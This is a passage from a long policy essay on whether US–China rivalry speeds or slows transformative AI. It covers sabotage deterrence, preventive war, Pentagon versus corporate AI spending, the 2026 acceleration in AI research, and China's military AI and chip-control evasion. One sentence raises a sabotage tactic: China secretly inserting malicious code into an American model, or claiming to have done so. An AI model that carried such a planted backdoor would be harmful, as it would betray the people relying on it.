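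Each side also approaches that line gradually, with AI taking over a little more of the research each year, so there may never be a day on which a rival can say that the other side has crossed it. Strategists call this "salami slicing". A rival also can't watch only for models built to do AI research, because a model that gets better at programming in general gets better at AI research too. Even developers often fail to predict what their next model will be able to do, and foreign spies know less than they do.

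Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang hoped that states could use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. Abecassis replies that this is circular, because a state needs inspections to know that its rival has crossed the line, and it can't credibly threaten to punish the rival without knowing that.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that in most projections an intelligence recursion takes months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to disrupt it. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need an exact threshold. American generals have indicated that they would respond with nuclear weapons to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure. Rivals don't know how destructive an attack would have to be, but none has taken down the American power grid.

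Wildeford and Delaney use the same American policy to make the opposite point. The 2018 US nuclear posture review said that a severe enough cyberattack might bring a nuclear response, so China would risk nuclear war by sabotaging an American AI project. The example does show that a vague threat can deter, but a threat that protects the American power grid would probably also deter China from sabotaging American data centres.

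Events so far favour the sceptics on this question. AI coding agents are now central to AI engineering, and Rendall and colleagues think this may be an early stage of AI improving itself. If so, the United States and China have let the process begin without treating it as a red line. A government may be waiting for a clearer sign, but the salami-slicing objection is that none may come.

### Whether sabotage would stop a project

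Abecassis also doubts that sabotage could do enough damage. Developers watch a model's performance closely during training, so they would probably notice interference, and they could restore a copy saved before it began. Attacks on hardware also have limits. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. AI chips come in several designs and belong to different operators in different places, and an operator who detected an attack could switch off the power.

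Missiles would not solve the problem either. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, the RAND political scientist Michael Mazarr argues that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney add that the country attacked could rebuild its data centres or move training elsewhere.

Hendrycks and Khoja think these critics overestimate how well AI projects can be defended. Data centres for frontier models cost billions of dollars and give off so much heat that they are hard to put underground, and security at most laboratories is lax. Delaney suggests that China could more cheaply insert hidden malicious code into an American model, or merely claim to have done so. The US armed forces might then be unable to trust their own AI with sensitive work, which would slow adoption even if frontier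 models kept improving.

Rivalry could slow AI development through sabotage, even if delaying a project is not enough to deter a government that believes world domination is at stake. In the tabletop exercises *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*, Abecassis often saw the American and Chinese teams secretly sabotage each other. Both kept developing AI, but more slowly, and no mixture of spying, cyberattacks and strikes stopped either. There were only a few games, and the players had nothing real to lose, but the exercises are still the most direct illustration of how rivalry might slow both countries.

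Outside such games, sabotage on this scale is still a prediction. In April 2025, Abecassis saw no threats or sabotage aimed at stopping AI progress, apart from export controls. Mazarr later found that neither government seemed to be thinking in these terms. American officials assume the United States is ahead and can stay there, and most reports suggest that Chinese experts see a gradual contest in which using AI matters as much as having the best model. Successful sabotage might stay secret, particularly if the victim mistook it for a technical fault.

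### Would either country attack first?

The most severe form of sabotage would be a preventive attack, which a state makes to weaken a rival before an expected conflict. RAND researchers Burdette and Demelash (2025) examined three scenarios in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* and concluded that the probability of war is low. They found war more likely when a country with AGI wants to remain the only one than when a country without it wants to stop a rival from getting it first.

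An attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI would delay the second AGI, not the first. It could still delay transformative AI if the resulting war damaged the economies that would have adopted the technology.

In *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, Delaney sees a significant risk that war will come before either country has superintelligence. The argument builds on a 1995 paper by James Fearon about why rational states fight. War is costly, so both sides would normally do better to agree to the terms that a war would produce. But a state on the verge of superintelligence cannot make a binding promise about how it will behave once nobody can resist it. China might therefore reject even a generous American offer and fight while it still could.

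In his own chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon weakens this argument by denying that AGI would make a nuclear power helpless. To disarm China, an attacker would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers and bombers at the same moment. Thousands of uncertain steps would have to go right without a realistic rehearsal. The defender could add decoys or, as a colleague suggested to Fearon, keep its missile submarines in large inland lakes. Fearon points out that nuclear weapons make North Korea quite secure against invasion by far richer states, despite its tiny economy. Leaders who accepted this reasoning would have little reason to risk war over a data centre. However, Mueller warns that leaders' decisions will depend on what they believe AGI can do, whether or not they are right.

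China may also have better options than an attack. Mueller suggests that it might let the Americans build AGI first and then copy it, expecting to use it better. China would then spy on American laboratories but want them to keep working. A defender of MAIM, commenting under Wildeford and Delaney's article, suggests that stealing a model is itself a kind of maiming, because it narrows the gap between the two countries. Theft might well reduce the danger of war, but it would speed up China's development without slowing America's.

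Delaney's review is unusual in putting numbers on these disagreements. It estimates a 70% chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence, a 60% chance that China will attack American AI projects if it expects this, and a 60% chance that the United States, if attacked, will back down instead of risking a world war. Their product is about 25%, which Delaney describes as the chance that such dynamics slow AI development by at least six months.

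By Delaney's own definitions, 25% is too low for the chance of a delay. The second step counts as true only if Chinese attacks delay American AI by at least six months, so the chance of such a delay is 70% of 60%, or 42%, whether or not the United States then backs down. The 25% is the chance that the delay happens and the United States also gives up its attempt to build superintelligence alone. All three estimates are one person's judgement. Burdette and Demelash's finding does not contradict them, since a country can cut cables and hack computers without going to war.

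If China were four months behind the United States and kept going, a six-month American delay would hold up the world's first superintelligence by only four months. Delaney thinks a China worried enough to attack would probably also agree to limit its own development, which would make the delay longer. That would require an agreement that each government could verify.

### Hurrying or hardening under threat

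The threat of sabotage could also speed up development. Mazarr points out that a state that reaches superintelligence before it is attacked may be able to prevent the attack, which would give it a strong reason to move quickly through the period when it is vulnerable. A commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian research organisation, similarly argues that each country would rather launch an unfinished and unsafe system than let the other launch first, because both would suffer in a catastrophe but only one would win the prize.

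Mazarr and two RAND colleagues had warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side watched the other so anxiously that it might attack by mistake. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor information and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). They argue that agreed steps of escalation, inspections and constant communication would reduce the danger. This is a fair argument for preferring MAIM to an unmanaged race, but it doesn't show that a government under threat would slow down.

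A government could instead protect its projects. Mueller lists air defences, concealment, stronger buildings, better cybersecurity and spare facilities. Most of these measures cost money before any attack occurs, and some slow the work, because tighter security makes researchers less efficient and duplicate sites tie up investment. Partial protection may achieve little, since an attacker can target whatever remains exposed. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that protection is expensive, but they count this in MAIM's favour because even a state that proceeds despite the threat has to spend money on protection that it could have spent on research. Protective measures are the most likely way for the threat of sabotage to slow both countries, because they require only that each country fear an attack.

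Yet protecting laboratories can make the remaining danger worse. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if laboratories became almost immune to hackers and saboteurs, only missile strikes could still threaten them, and a rival that wanted to stop a project would have no milder option to try first.

Other RAND work recommends protection for a different reason. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to make its AI industry resilient enough to survive an attack, partly so that conflict does not disrupt American progress. They do not want to restrict its pace. Mazarr similarly proposes that the two countries promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and that the United States disperse and defend its own projects and keep investing so that it does not fall behind.

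Under either plan, the United States would accept some delay now to guard against a much longer one later. A government that thinks a few months will decide the contest may refuse to accept that delay. Mueller observes that the more valuable a state believes it is to develop AGI first, the more serious any impediment to its progress will seem.

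## The case that companies set the pace, tested against military spending

The third view is that competition between companies, most of them American, sets the pace of AI development, and that they would build their next models about as fast if the Pentagon bought nothing. Customers pay for better models, and investors fund the companies they expect to attract more customers. A company that falls a few months behind loses business to its competitors, regardless of military tensions between the United States and China.

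The companies' own caution about what they publish fits this view. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers move faster. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published a record of the company's training progress but worried that it would show competitors where OpenAI stood. Those competitors include Chinese companies, but the closest are American.

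Anthropic's experience is a rough test. The Pentagon moved its classified work off Anthropic's models after the dispute over military use, yet METR judged in October 2026 that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Losing a military customer evidently did not stop a leading developer from speeding up. But this is only one company, and it still benefited from any investment or political support that fear of China had brought to the whole industry.

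The view that companies set the pace is wrong if military spending is large enough to change the pace directly, or if a small amount of it attracts a lot of private money.

### Drone budgets and data-centre budgets

In February 2026 Amazon told investors that it expected to spend about $200 billion on capital projects during the year. Alphabet, Google's parent company, expected to spend $175 billion to $185 billion, and Meta $115 billion to $135 billion. Microsoft gave no figure for the calendar year but was spending at a rate of about $150 billion. Together that is roughly $650 billion, most of it for data centres. Some of the money pays for warehouses and ordinary cloud services, and many of the AI chips will serve customers instead of training new models. But the total leaves out other large builders such as Oracle.

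The Pentagon's spending on autonomy is much smaller but growing quickly. For fiscal 2026, which ended in September 2026, the Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems. Its fiscal 2027 request includes $53.6 billion for what its acting comptroller, Jules Hurst, described at a briefing as "autonomy, drone platforms and contested logistics" (DefenseScoop, 2026). The categories don't match exactly, so the apparent fourfold increase is only a rough guide to the growth.

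Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) reports that the budget of the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which tests and evaluates autonomous systems, would grow from $225.9 million to $54.6 billion, about 240 times as much. That multiple is a poor measure of the growth of military AI, because the Pentagon was already buying autonomous systems through other offices.

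Very little of this is for general AI research. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*, breaks down the $53.6 billion. Unmanned systems would get $16.9 billion, defences against them $14.4 billion, logistics $13.5 billion, and institutional systems and staff $4.3 billion. The remaining $4.5 billion is for "collaborative autonomy", the item closest to AI research, though still very different from training a frontier model.

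In October 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said the Pentagon was seeking roughly $50 billion more to build autonomous and robotic systems in large numbers. Oliverio notes that it is unclear whether this money overlaps with the $53.6 billion or would all go to drones, so the two sums can't safely be added. Hegseth spoke of hundreds of thousands of one-way attack drones this year and millions in later years. Such drones need few of the chips used to train frontier models.

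The Pentagon's direct payments to frontier developers are even smaller. In the summer of 2025, it awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each.

| Spending | Amount | As a share of the four companies' plans |
|---|---|---|
| Capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft, 2026 | about $650 billion | 100% |
| Pentagon request for autonomy, drones and logistics, fiscal 2027 | $53.6 billion | 8% |
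| Pentagon request for autonomous systems, fiscal 2026 | $13.4 billion | 2% |
| Collaborative autonomy, part of the fiscal 2027 request | $4.5 billion | 0.7% |
| Contracts with four frontier developers, 2025 (maximum) | $0.8 billion | 0.1% |

The comparison omits two kinds of military spending that could matter more: classified spending, which could include work on frontier models, and spending on computing infrastructure. According to the defence publisher Janes, the fiscal 2027 request treats AI and data infrastructure as a presidential priority alongside drones. Spending on government data centres bears more directly on frontier AI than spending on drones, because it buys the kind of chip that frontier AI uses. But if those data centres mainly run models that companies have already trained, they will speed up adoption more than frontier development.

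Not all of the money is a response to China, either. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* justifies higher defence spending by citing the threat from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea together, and the lessons of recent fighting. Even without a rivalry with China, the United States would surely have wanted more drones after watching the war in Ukraine.

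The figures for 2027 are also requests, which Congress may not grant. Breaking Defense (2026) reported in April that most of the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group's money depends on reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass a budget bill by simple majority. The White House put $350 billion of its $1.5 trillion defence request into such a bill. *Pentagon may ‘sacrifice’ traditional weapons to buy more drones if reconciliation fails* (Freedberg, 2026) reports that two senior Republican senators, Susan Collins and Mitch McConnell, said in June that they doubted the bill could pass. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said that without the bill the department would consider cutting expensive traditional weapons to protect the drones, but would buy fewer drones and move more slowly. If it did, the money for drones would come from jets and missiles, and frontier AI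 would hardly be affected.

Even money that Congress has approved can be slow to reach companies. The Senate Appropriations Committee found that almost a year after Congress passed its 2025 reconciliation law, the Pentagon had committed only half of the defence money in it. For fiscal 2027, the committee moved nearly $69 billion of the administration's one-time requests into the regular annual budget, according to its summary, *Defense, 2027*. That should make the funding steadier, but much of the committee's bill pays for older kinds of weapon, including $40.6 billion for multiyear contracts covering nine types of munition.

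### The Iran war and the accounts that buy software

The war with Iran, which began on February 28, 2026, may have reduced military spending on some AI software. The Pentagon usually pays for the AI tools that its commands use out of its operations and maintenance accounts, which also cover fuel, training and repairs, and the war drew heavily on those accounts.

*The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem* (Lackey, 2026) makes this argument. Lackey's firm, Onebrief, sells AI planning software to American military commands, which gives Lackey a financial interest in the argument, but the main figures come from officials. Hurst told the House Appropriations Committee in May that operations in Iran had cost $29 billion so far, and the Pentagon acknowledged the figure was incomplete. Admiral Daryl Caudle, the head of the Navy, said the Navy had not budgeted for the war and was cutting training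 exercises and flight hours.

In June the White House asked Congress for $87.6 billion in emergency money, of which $67.1 billion was for defence. That included $17.3 billion for operating costs and $21 billion to replace munitions. The request had no line for AI software, although Trump had ordered agencies earlier that month to adopt AI faster. The closest item was $5.1 billion for "cybersecurity and autonomy", with no detail about what it would buy.

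These figures show strain on the accounts, but not how much AI software the Pentagon went without. Lackey gives no figure for cancelled or delayed software orders, and the number of people using Maven doubled between January and September. The Pentagon may have protected its largest AI programmes while smaller suppliers waited. Either way, the strain affects the Pentagon's adoption of AI. A delayed order for planning software is a serious problem for a firm like Onebrief, but would scarcely change what Google spends on its next model.

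### When defence money draws in private money

A comparison of budgets could still understate the effect of military demand, because government research can lead companies to do more research of their own. *The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (2019), by the economists Enrico Moretti, Claudia Steinwender and John Van Reenen, found that it does. The paper used 23 years of data on 26 industries across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and separate data on French firms over time.

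Governments may give money to industries that were about to grow anyway, so Moretti and colleagues isolated the effect of government money by using changes in each country's total defence research budget, which often depend on wars and politics. They used these changes to predict how much each industry's funding would rise. When the total rises, an industry that has traditionally received a large share, such as aerospace, gets a large increase whatever its commercial prospects. On average, a 10% rise in government-funded research led companies in the same industry to spend 4.3% more of their own money on research. The companies also employed more research staff, so the money did not simply raise the wages of existing staff.

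This is the best statistical evidence against the view that military demand adds little, but the estimate is hard to apply to frontier AI. Suppose the government pays for $1 of AI research for every $100 that companies spend. A 10% increase in government funding would be 10 cents. If private research then rose by 4.3%, companies would spend another $4.30, so each extra government dollar would have drawn in $43 of private spending, which is hard to believe. The estimate describes industries where the government often pays for a substantial part of the research, but it pays for only a tiny share of frontier AI research.

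Companies are also more likely to invest if they expect military demand to last. The Senate Appropriations Committee complained that paying for long-term needs with one-time money undermines the stable signals that encourage private research and new factories. Hegseth described the $50 billion for autonomous systems as a one-time investment. Some private money has still followed military demand. Lackey writes that investors have put very large sums into defence technology start-ups, most of which rely on government contracts, although the sector receives less than 1% of Pentagon contract spending. But most of these companies make drones, sensors and military software, and few train frontier models.

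Military demand had a much larger effect on early integrated circuits, the ancestors of today's AI chips. Jack Kilby at Texas Instruments and Robert Noyce at Fairchild Semiconductor invented them in 1958 and 1959, before any large market existed. The economist John Tilton showed in *International Diffusion of Technology* (1971) that the US government bought the entire American output in 1962, at an average price of $50 each. The main early uses were the guidance computers of the Minuteman II missile and the Apollo spacecraft. By 1968 the average price had fallen to $2.33 and the government's share to 37%.

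Missile and spacecraft designers, unlike most civilian customers, were willing to pay $50 for an integrated circuit that did the work of a few cheap transistors, because they needed to save weight and avoid failures. Their orders gave manufacturers the volume and experience to cut costs, and commercial buyers followed. Rivalry with the Soviet Union almost certainly made cheap integrated circuits available sooner, perhaps by several years, though nobody can say how soon commercial demand alone would have produced them.

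Frontier AI in 2026, unlike the early integrated circuit, already has many civilian buyers. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in November that sales to enterprises now bring in most of the company's revenue, EconoTimes reported. Military orders matter most when a technology has no other buyers, so the integrated circuit is a better guide to technologies that civilians do not yet want at the current price. If a new type of AI chip were too expensive for cloud companies but valuable in a missile, Pentagon orders could again bring the price down.

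### The Strategic Computing Initiative

The United States has also tried to speed up AI directly because it feared a foreign rival. In 1982 Japan began its Fifth Generation project, a government plan to build computers that could reason. Many Americans feared that Japan would overtake them in computing as it had in cars and memory chips. The Pentagon's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) responded in 1983 with the Strategic Computing Initiative, which spent about $1 billion over the following decade.

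*Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002) describes a DARPA programme to advance chips, computer designs and AI software together, and to prove them in three military applications: a self-driving vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help naval commanders manage a battle. The programme did not produce the promised machine intelligence. The vehicle was eventually able to follow roads at low speed but was far from ready for a battlefield, and DARPA ended the vehicle project in the late 1980s. The pilot's assistant never entered service. DARPA gradually turned from AI towards high-performance computing.

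Some of the money supported early parallel computers, which split a task among many processors, and research on speech recognition and computer vision. It also trained people who went on to work in those fields. These results helped AI, but only decades later, and it is hard to say how much sooner they arrived because of the programme.

Japan's project ended in 1992 without reaching its most ambitious goals either. Fear of Japan had led the United States to spend a large sum without bringing human-level AI noticeably closer. The Strategic Computing Initiative's expert systems relied on hand-written rules, and the computers of the 1980s were far too slow for the methods that later succeeded. More money could not quickly remove those obstacles. Companies in 2026 have methods that improve reliably with more compute, so a dollar probably buys much more progress now than it did in 1983. The initiative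 is therefore weak evidence that a crash programme would fail today, but better evidence that a rival's announcement can lead a government to spend more even when the rival turns out not to be much of a threat.

### How much time extra money might save

Suppose, purely for illustration, that transformative AI is five years away at the current level of investment, and that the rate of progress is proportional to the square root of investment. Quadrupling investment would then double the rate. If investment rises by a fraction *x* and stays there, the remaining time falls from 5 years to 5/√(1 + *x*) years.

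With 2% more money, progress is about 1% faster and transformative AI arrives about 18 days sooner. Doubling the money brings it forward by about 1.5 years. The exponent is a guess, so the table also shows results for a lower and a higher one.

| Extra investment | Exponent 0.25 | Exponent 0.5 | Exponent 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 9 days | 18 days | 36 days |
| 8% | 35 days | 69 days | 135 days |
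| 100% | 10 months | 18 months | 30 months |

The first two rows correspond roughly to the Pentagon's requests for autonomy in fiscal 2026 and 2027, compared with the companies' $650 billion. They greatly overstate the effect because they count all the money for drones and logistics as spending on frontier AI. If just the $4.5 billion for collaborative autonomy went to frontier AI every year, it would save about six days, assuming an exponent of 0.5.

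The effect is small because the United States has chosen to spend little of its large defence budget on frontier AI. Moving a tenth of the $1.5 trillion request into frontier AI would add about 23% to the companies' spending. If the government kept this up, and the companies did not cut back in response, transformative AI would arrive almost six months sooner. The Manhattan Project-like programme that the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission proposed could therefore matter a good deal.

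The example also leaves out ways a government can help without spending much. A company with enough money for a data centre may still wait years for permits, a grid connection or gas turbines. If officials approve a power plant a year early because they fear China, they may do more for frontier AI than a large contract would. The formula can't show this, because in it more spending, whether by companies or the government, always produces more progress. If power is the limit, another $50 billion from the government might only raise the price of electricity and chips.

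Investors' expectations could matter even more. An investor who believes that Washington will not let a leading AI company fail, because China would benefit, will lend to it at a lower interest rate. In November 2025 OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, suggested that the government might "backstop" the company's borrowing, then withdrew the remark the same day. If expected government support raised the four companies' spending by 10%, the extra $65 billion a year would exceed the whole drone request and, in the example, save almost three months. Nobody has measured whether investors expect this support or how much investment that expectation explains. This is the largest gap in the case that military rivalry adds little, because companies can cite China to win favours that never appear in a military budget.

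### The acceleration of 2026

Frontier AI progress sped up in 2026, and the reasons bear on whether military spending contributed. The clearest sign of the speedup is in pretraining, the first and usually longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers measure the model's errors on text it has not seen. This measure is called the loss, or log-perplexity, and lower is better.

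In November 2026 OpenAI published loss figures for 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, all measured on the same set of its own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. The multiple depends on how one fits the trend, and Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish summary of METR's work, gives a range of four to ten.

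This doesn't mean that AI as a whole is improving seven times as fast. Techkoll reports that neither Epoch AI's capability index nor METR's own shows a matching change in trend. METR's tentative explanation is that models also differ in how well they use additional output, such as long chains of reasoning, so they can improve on tests while their pretraining loss barely changes. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that this loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which a model learns from rewards for good answers. Kaplan also published Anthropic's loss curve, which seems to have fallen faster in 2026 too, though less clearly than OpenAI's.

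Some of the break may come from the measurement. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post by Zvi Mowshowitz on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is an artefact, and that OpenAI admits its test set is small. Mowshowitz doubts that these problems explain the jump. OpenAI's pretraining hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so most of its progress in that period came from reasoning models and other later training. The flat line before February 2026 makes the rise after it look steeper.

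The simplest explanation starts from that flat stretch. According to the pseudonymous gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated research at once, and used computing power it had built up in the meantime. Brockman had described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition. The explanation fits the timing well, but gw offers it only as the one that others must beat. If it is right, OpenAI was partly catching up with where it would otherwise have been, and the fast pace may not last.

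Better training data is another possible cause. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with each combination of public data and public model designs from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. The study ended before the acceleration and used far less compute than a frontier model needs. Patel and Han warn that data quality may matter less for large models, and that better designs have also made large training runs possible.

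AI itself may now be the most important cause of faster AI progress at Anthropic. METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that the figure falls to 1.4 when the data include other companies' models. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI's help with research, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation.

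Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concludes that Anthropic has probably passed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which requires progress to be twice as fast and AI to be a plausible cause. The case is weaker than this conclusion suggests, because METR had no decisive evidence about AI's role, Anthropic's staff disagreed about it, and AI systems had not yet done major training work on their own.

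In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of comments begun in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist suggests instead that Anthropic may have got the same benefit from reinforcement learning as OpenAI, a year later. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's rate of improvement rose by a similar amount, but only in late 2025. If so, the frontier did not speed up twice, and one American company took the lead from another, much as the commercial view would predict.

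Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, attributes the speedup partly to progress becoming easier, for example through reinforcement learning, and partly to AI adding to the supply of research labour. Davidson thinks AI's contribution has already roughly doubled the pace without running into a shortage of compute, but that such a shortage could still come.

None of these explanations involves the armed forces. Repaired training methods, better data, reinforcement learning and AI research assistants all came from companies trying to improve their own products. The rivalry could have contributed earlier if fear of China helped fund the computing power that OpenAI had in reserve, but there is no evidence that it did.

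If the acceleration lasts, military budgets will also have less time to affect progress. If transformative AI were two years away instead of five, the 2% increase in the earlier example would bring it forward by about a week. After almost a year, the Pentagon had committed only half of its last large one-time sum. But rapid progress could also persuade officials that a decisive advantage is within reach, and their government might then spend far more than it does now.

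## What China is building, and what chip controls have done to the pace

In the 1980s, Washington spent heavily to counter a Japanese threat that never arrived. Whether American fears about China are better founded depends on what China is trying to build. There is plenty of evidence that Beijing wants armed forces equipped with AI and an economy that uses AI everywhere, but much less that it is trying to build superintelligence.

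### AI in the People's Liberation Army

On July 30, 2026, Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the Communist Party's senior leadership, that China should gradually establish an "intelligent military system". According to Xinhua's *Xi stresses political guidance, innovation in military modernization* (2026), he called for more military use of unmanned intelligent technology and for better information networks, and said modernisation should be judged by combat capability. The published account describes a programme of drones, networks and training for the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, and does not mention AGI or frontier models.

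The number of articles about AI in *PLA Daily*, the Chinese military's official newspaper, rose from 967 in 2018 to 2,513 in 2025. Articles asserting that a human commander has the final say over AI rose by a larger proportion, from 45 to 153. *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* (Lim, 2026) reports these counts from a search of more than 145,000 articles that the newspaper published between January 2018 and June 2026.

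Lim searched the full text for Chinese terms about AI, command and party control, then sorted the articles by combinations of keywords and nearby phrases, such as "the commander decides". Nobody coded the articles by hand, so the counts show how often certain phrases appear, not each article's argument. The newspaper belongs to the Central Military Commission, the body that commands the PLA, and prints only what the institution has authorised. Its articles therefore show the official position, but not what officers privately believe, how much the PLA spends on AI or how well its systems work.

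Xi has been removing the PLA's top commanders, although the official position is that commanders are irreplaceable. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli, the last two men at the top of the PLA with substantial operational experience. Five of the six members Xi appointed to the Central Military Commission in 2022 are now gone. Lim thinks Xi distrusts the PLA's commanders and hopes AI can compensate for them. Nobody outside the leadership can check this interpretation of Xi's motives. If it is right, Xi would want military AI even without an American rival, and the rivalry would not explain that part of China's effort.

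Procurement records are better evidence of what the PLA is buying. Costello's *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls* (2026) analyses more than 3,800 military and government records for the data company WireScreen. Military buyers kept obtaining restricted Nvidia chips through a network of 374 organisations, including shell companies and firms that rent out computing power. Some records concealed the American chips by describing the servers that contained them as domestic. According to The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls*, PLA units and academies asked for specific chip models 540 times between 2019 and 2025, and nearly half of the requests were for Nvidia's A100 and A800. Costello concludes that the controls caused friction and shortages but did not cut off the PLA's supply.

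The known quantities of restricted chips are tiny. *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026), from C4ADS, a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, counted at least 56, worth $1.7 million, in contracts that Chinese universities and research institutes signed between July 2025 and mid-January 2026. The true number is probably higher, because buyers often conceal such chips in large mixed orders. But training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips, so even 100 times as many as C4ADS found would not be enough. A few dozen chips can run existing models or train small ones, for example to recognise targets. The OECD's *Chinese Military-Affiliated Institutions Seek Advanced Nvidia AI Chips Despite Export Controls* (2026) summarises reports that several military and defence-linked universities had also tried to buy or rent the newer, more advanced H200.

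The PLA turns to civilian companies for large models, much as the Pentagon does. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology found PLA requests for firms to install models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and iFlytek, according to the center's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a 2025 essay against the chip controls, argues that the companies with China's most advanced models have little or no link to its military. The procurement requests make that claim hard to accept without qualification. However, the PLA can use DeepSeek's open-weight models without paying DeepSeek, so military use does not show that military money speeds up the development of China's frontier models.

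Experts told Euronews that the extent of China's military AI remains unclear, despite the country's public displays of drones and robot dogs (Anna Desmarais, *‘AI is the key to global power status’*, 2026).

### AI across the economy

Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers want to use AI to improve manufacturing, healthcare, scientific research and government services, and are not aiming for AGI. Chan (2026), *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D*, and Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* argue that China is competing in several other races: to make models cheaper to run, to get more people to use them, and to put AI into machines.

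Robots are a priority in China's latest Five-Year Plan and a main target of a new $138 billion state venture capital fund. Unitree, a Chinese robot maker, said it built more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Chinese companies also release many of their best AI models with open weights, and developers now download Chinese models more often than American ones from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them.

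This strategy could bring transformative AI closer without a race to AGI. A country with many robots and factories may change its economy with AI sooner than a country with a better model but fewer of both. But Beijing would want higher productivity even without a military rival, so rivalry with the United States can explain only part of this effort.

Chan attributes China's choice to Beijing's policy and to Chinese companies' lack of chips and capital. If policy is the main reason, China might keep to its present course even with unlimited chips, but if the shortage matters more, Chinese companies might turn towards AGI as soon as they had enough chips and capital.

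### Whether China is trying to build superintelligence

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, argues in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that the story of a race to superintelligence is mainly American, and disputes that China is already racing for it. Ó hÉigeartaigh does find it plausible, in a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, that AI could at some point let the leader hold its advantage indefinitely.

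American companies had a commercial interest in the idea of an AI race with China. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how Palantir and Scale AI pressed for a larger Pentagon AI budget by pointing to China. Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, warned a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. The Pentagon's AI request rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, and both companies won several contracts. The timing does not prove that the lobbying worked, and the companies' claims could be true even though they stood to profit from them. Union of Concerned Scientists' *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI* similarly argues that the idea of a race has too much influence on American thinking.

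The best evidence against Ó hÉigeartaigh comes from Chinese companies. Amadori and colleagues list Alibaba among the established companies that explicitly aim for superintelligence, and cite a report that its chief executive, Eddie Wu, had made AGI the company's primary objective. In September 2025 Wu told an Alibaba conference that AGI was only a starting point and that superintelligence was the ultimate goal. Chan acknowledges that DeepSeek also talks of building AGI. So at least two of China's leading developers share OpenAI's goal of building AGI, though neither has said it is acting on the state's orders.

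The evidence about China's leaders is more indirect. Chan describes their drive to make chips domestically as "Manhattan Project-like", and in the Five-Year Plan they promise "extraordinary measures" to overcome American controls. Because every use of AI needs chips, this drive does not show that they plan to build superintelligence. A domestic chip supply would, however, make such a plan much easier to carry out later.

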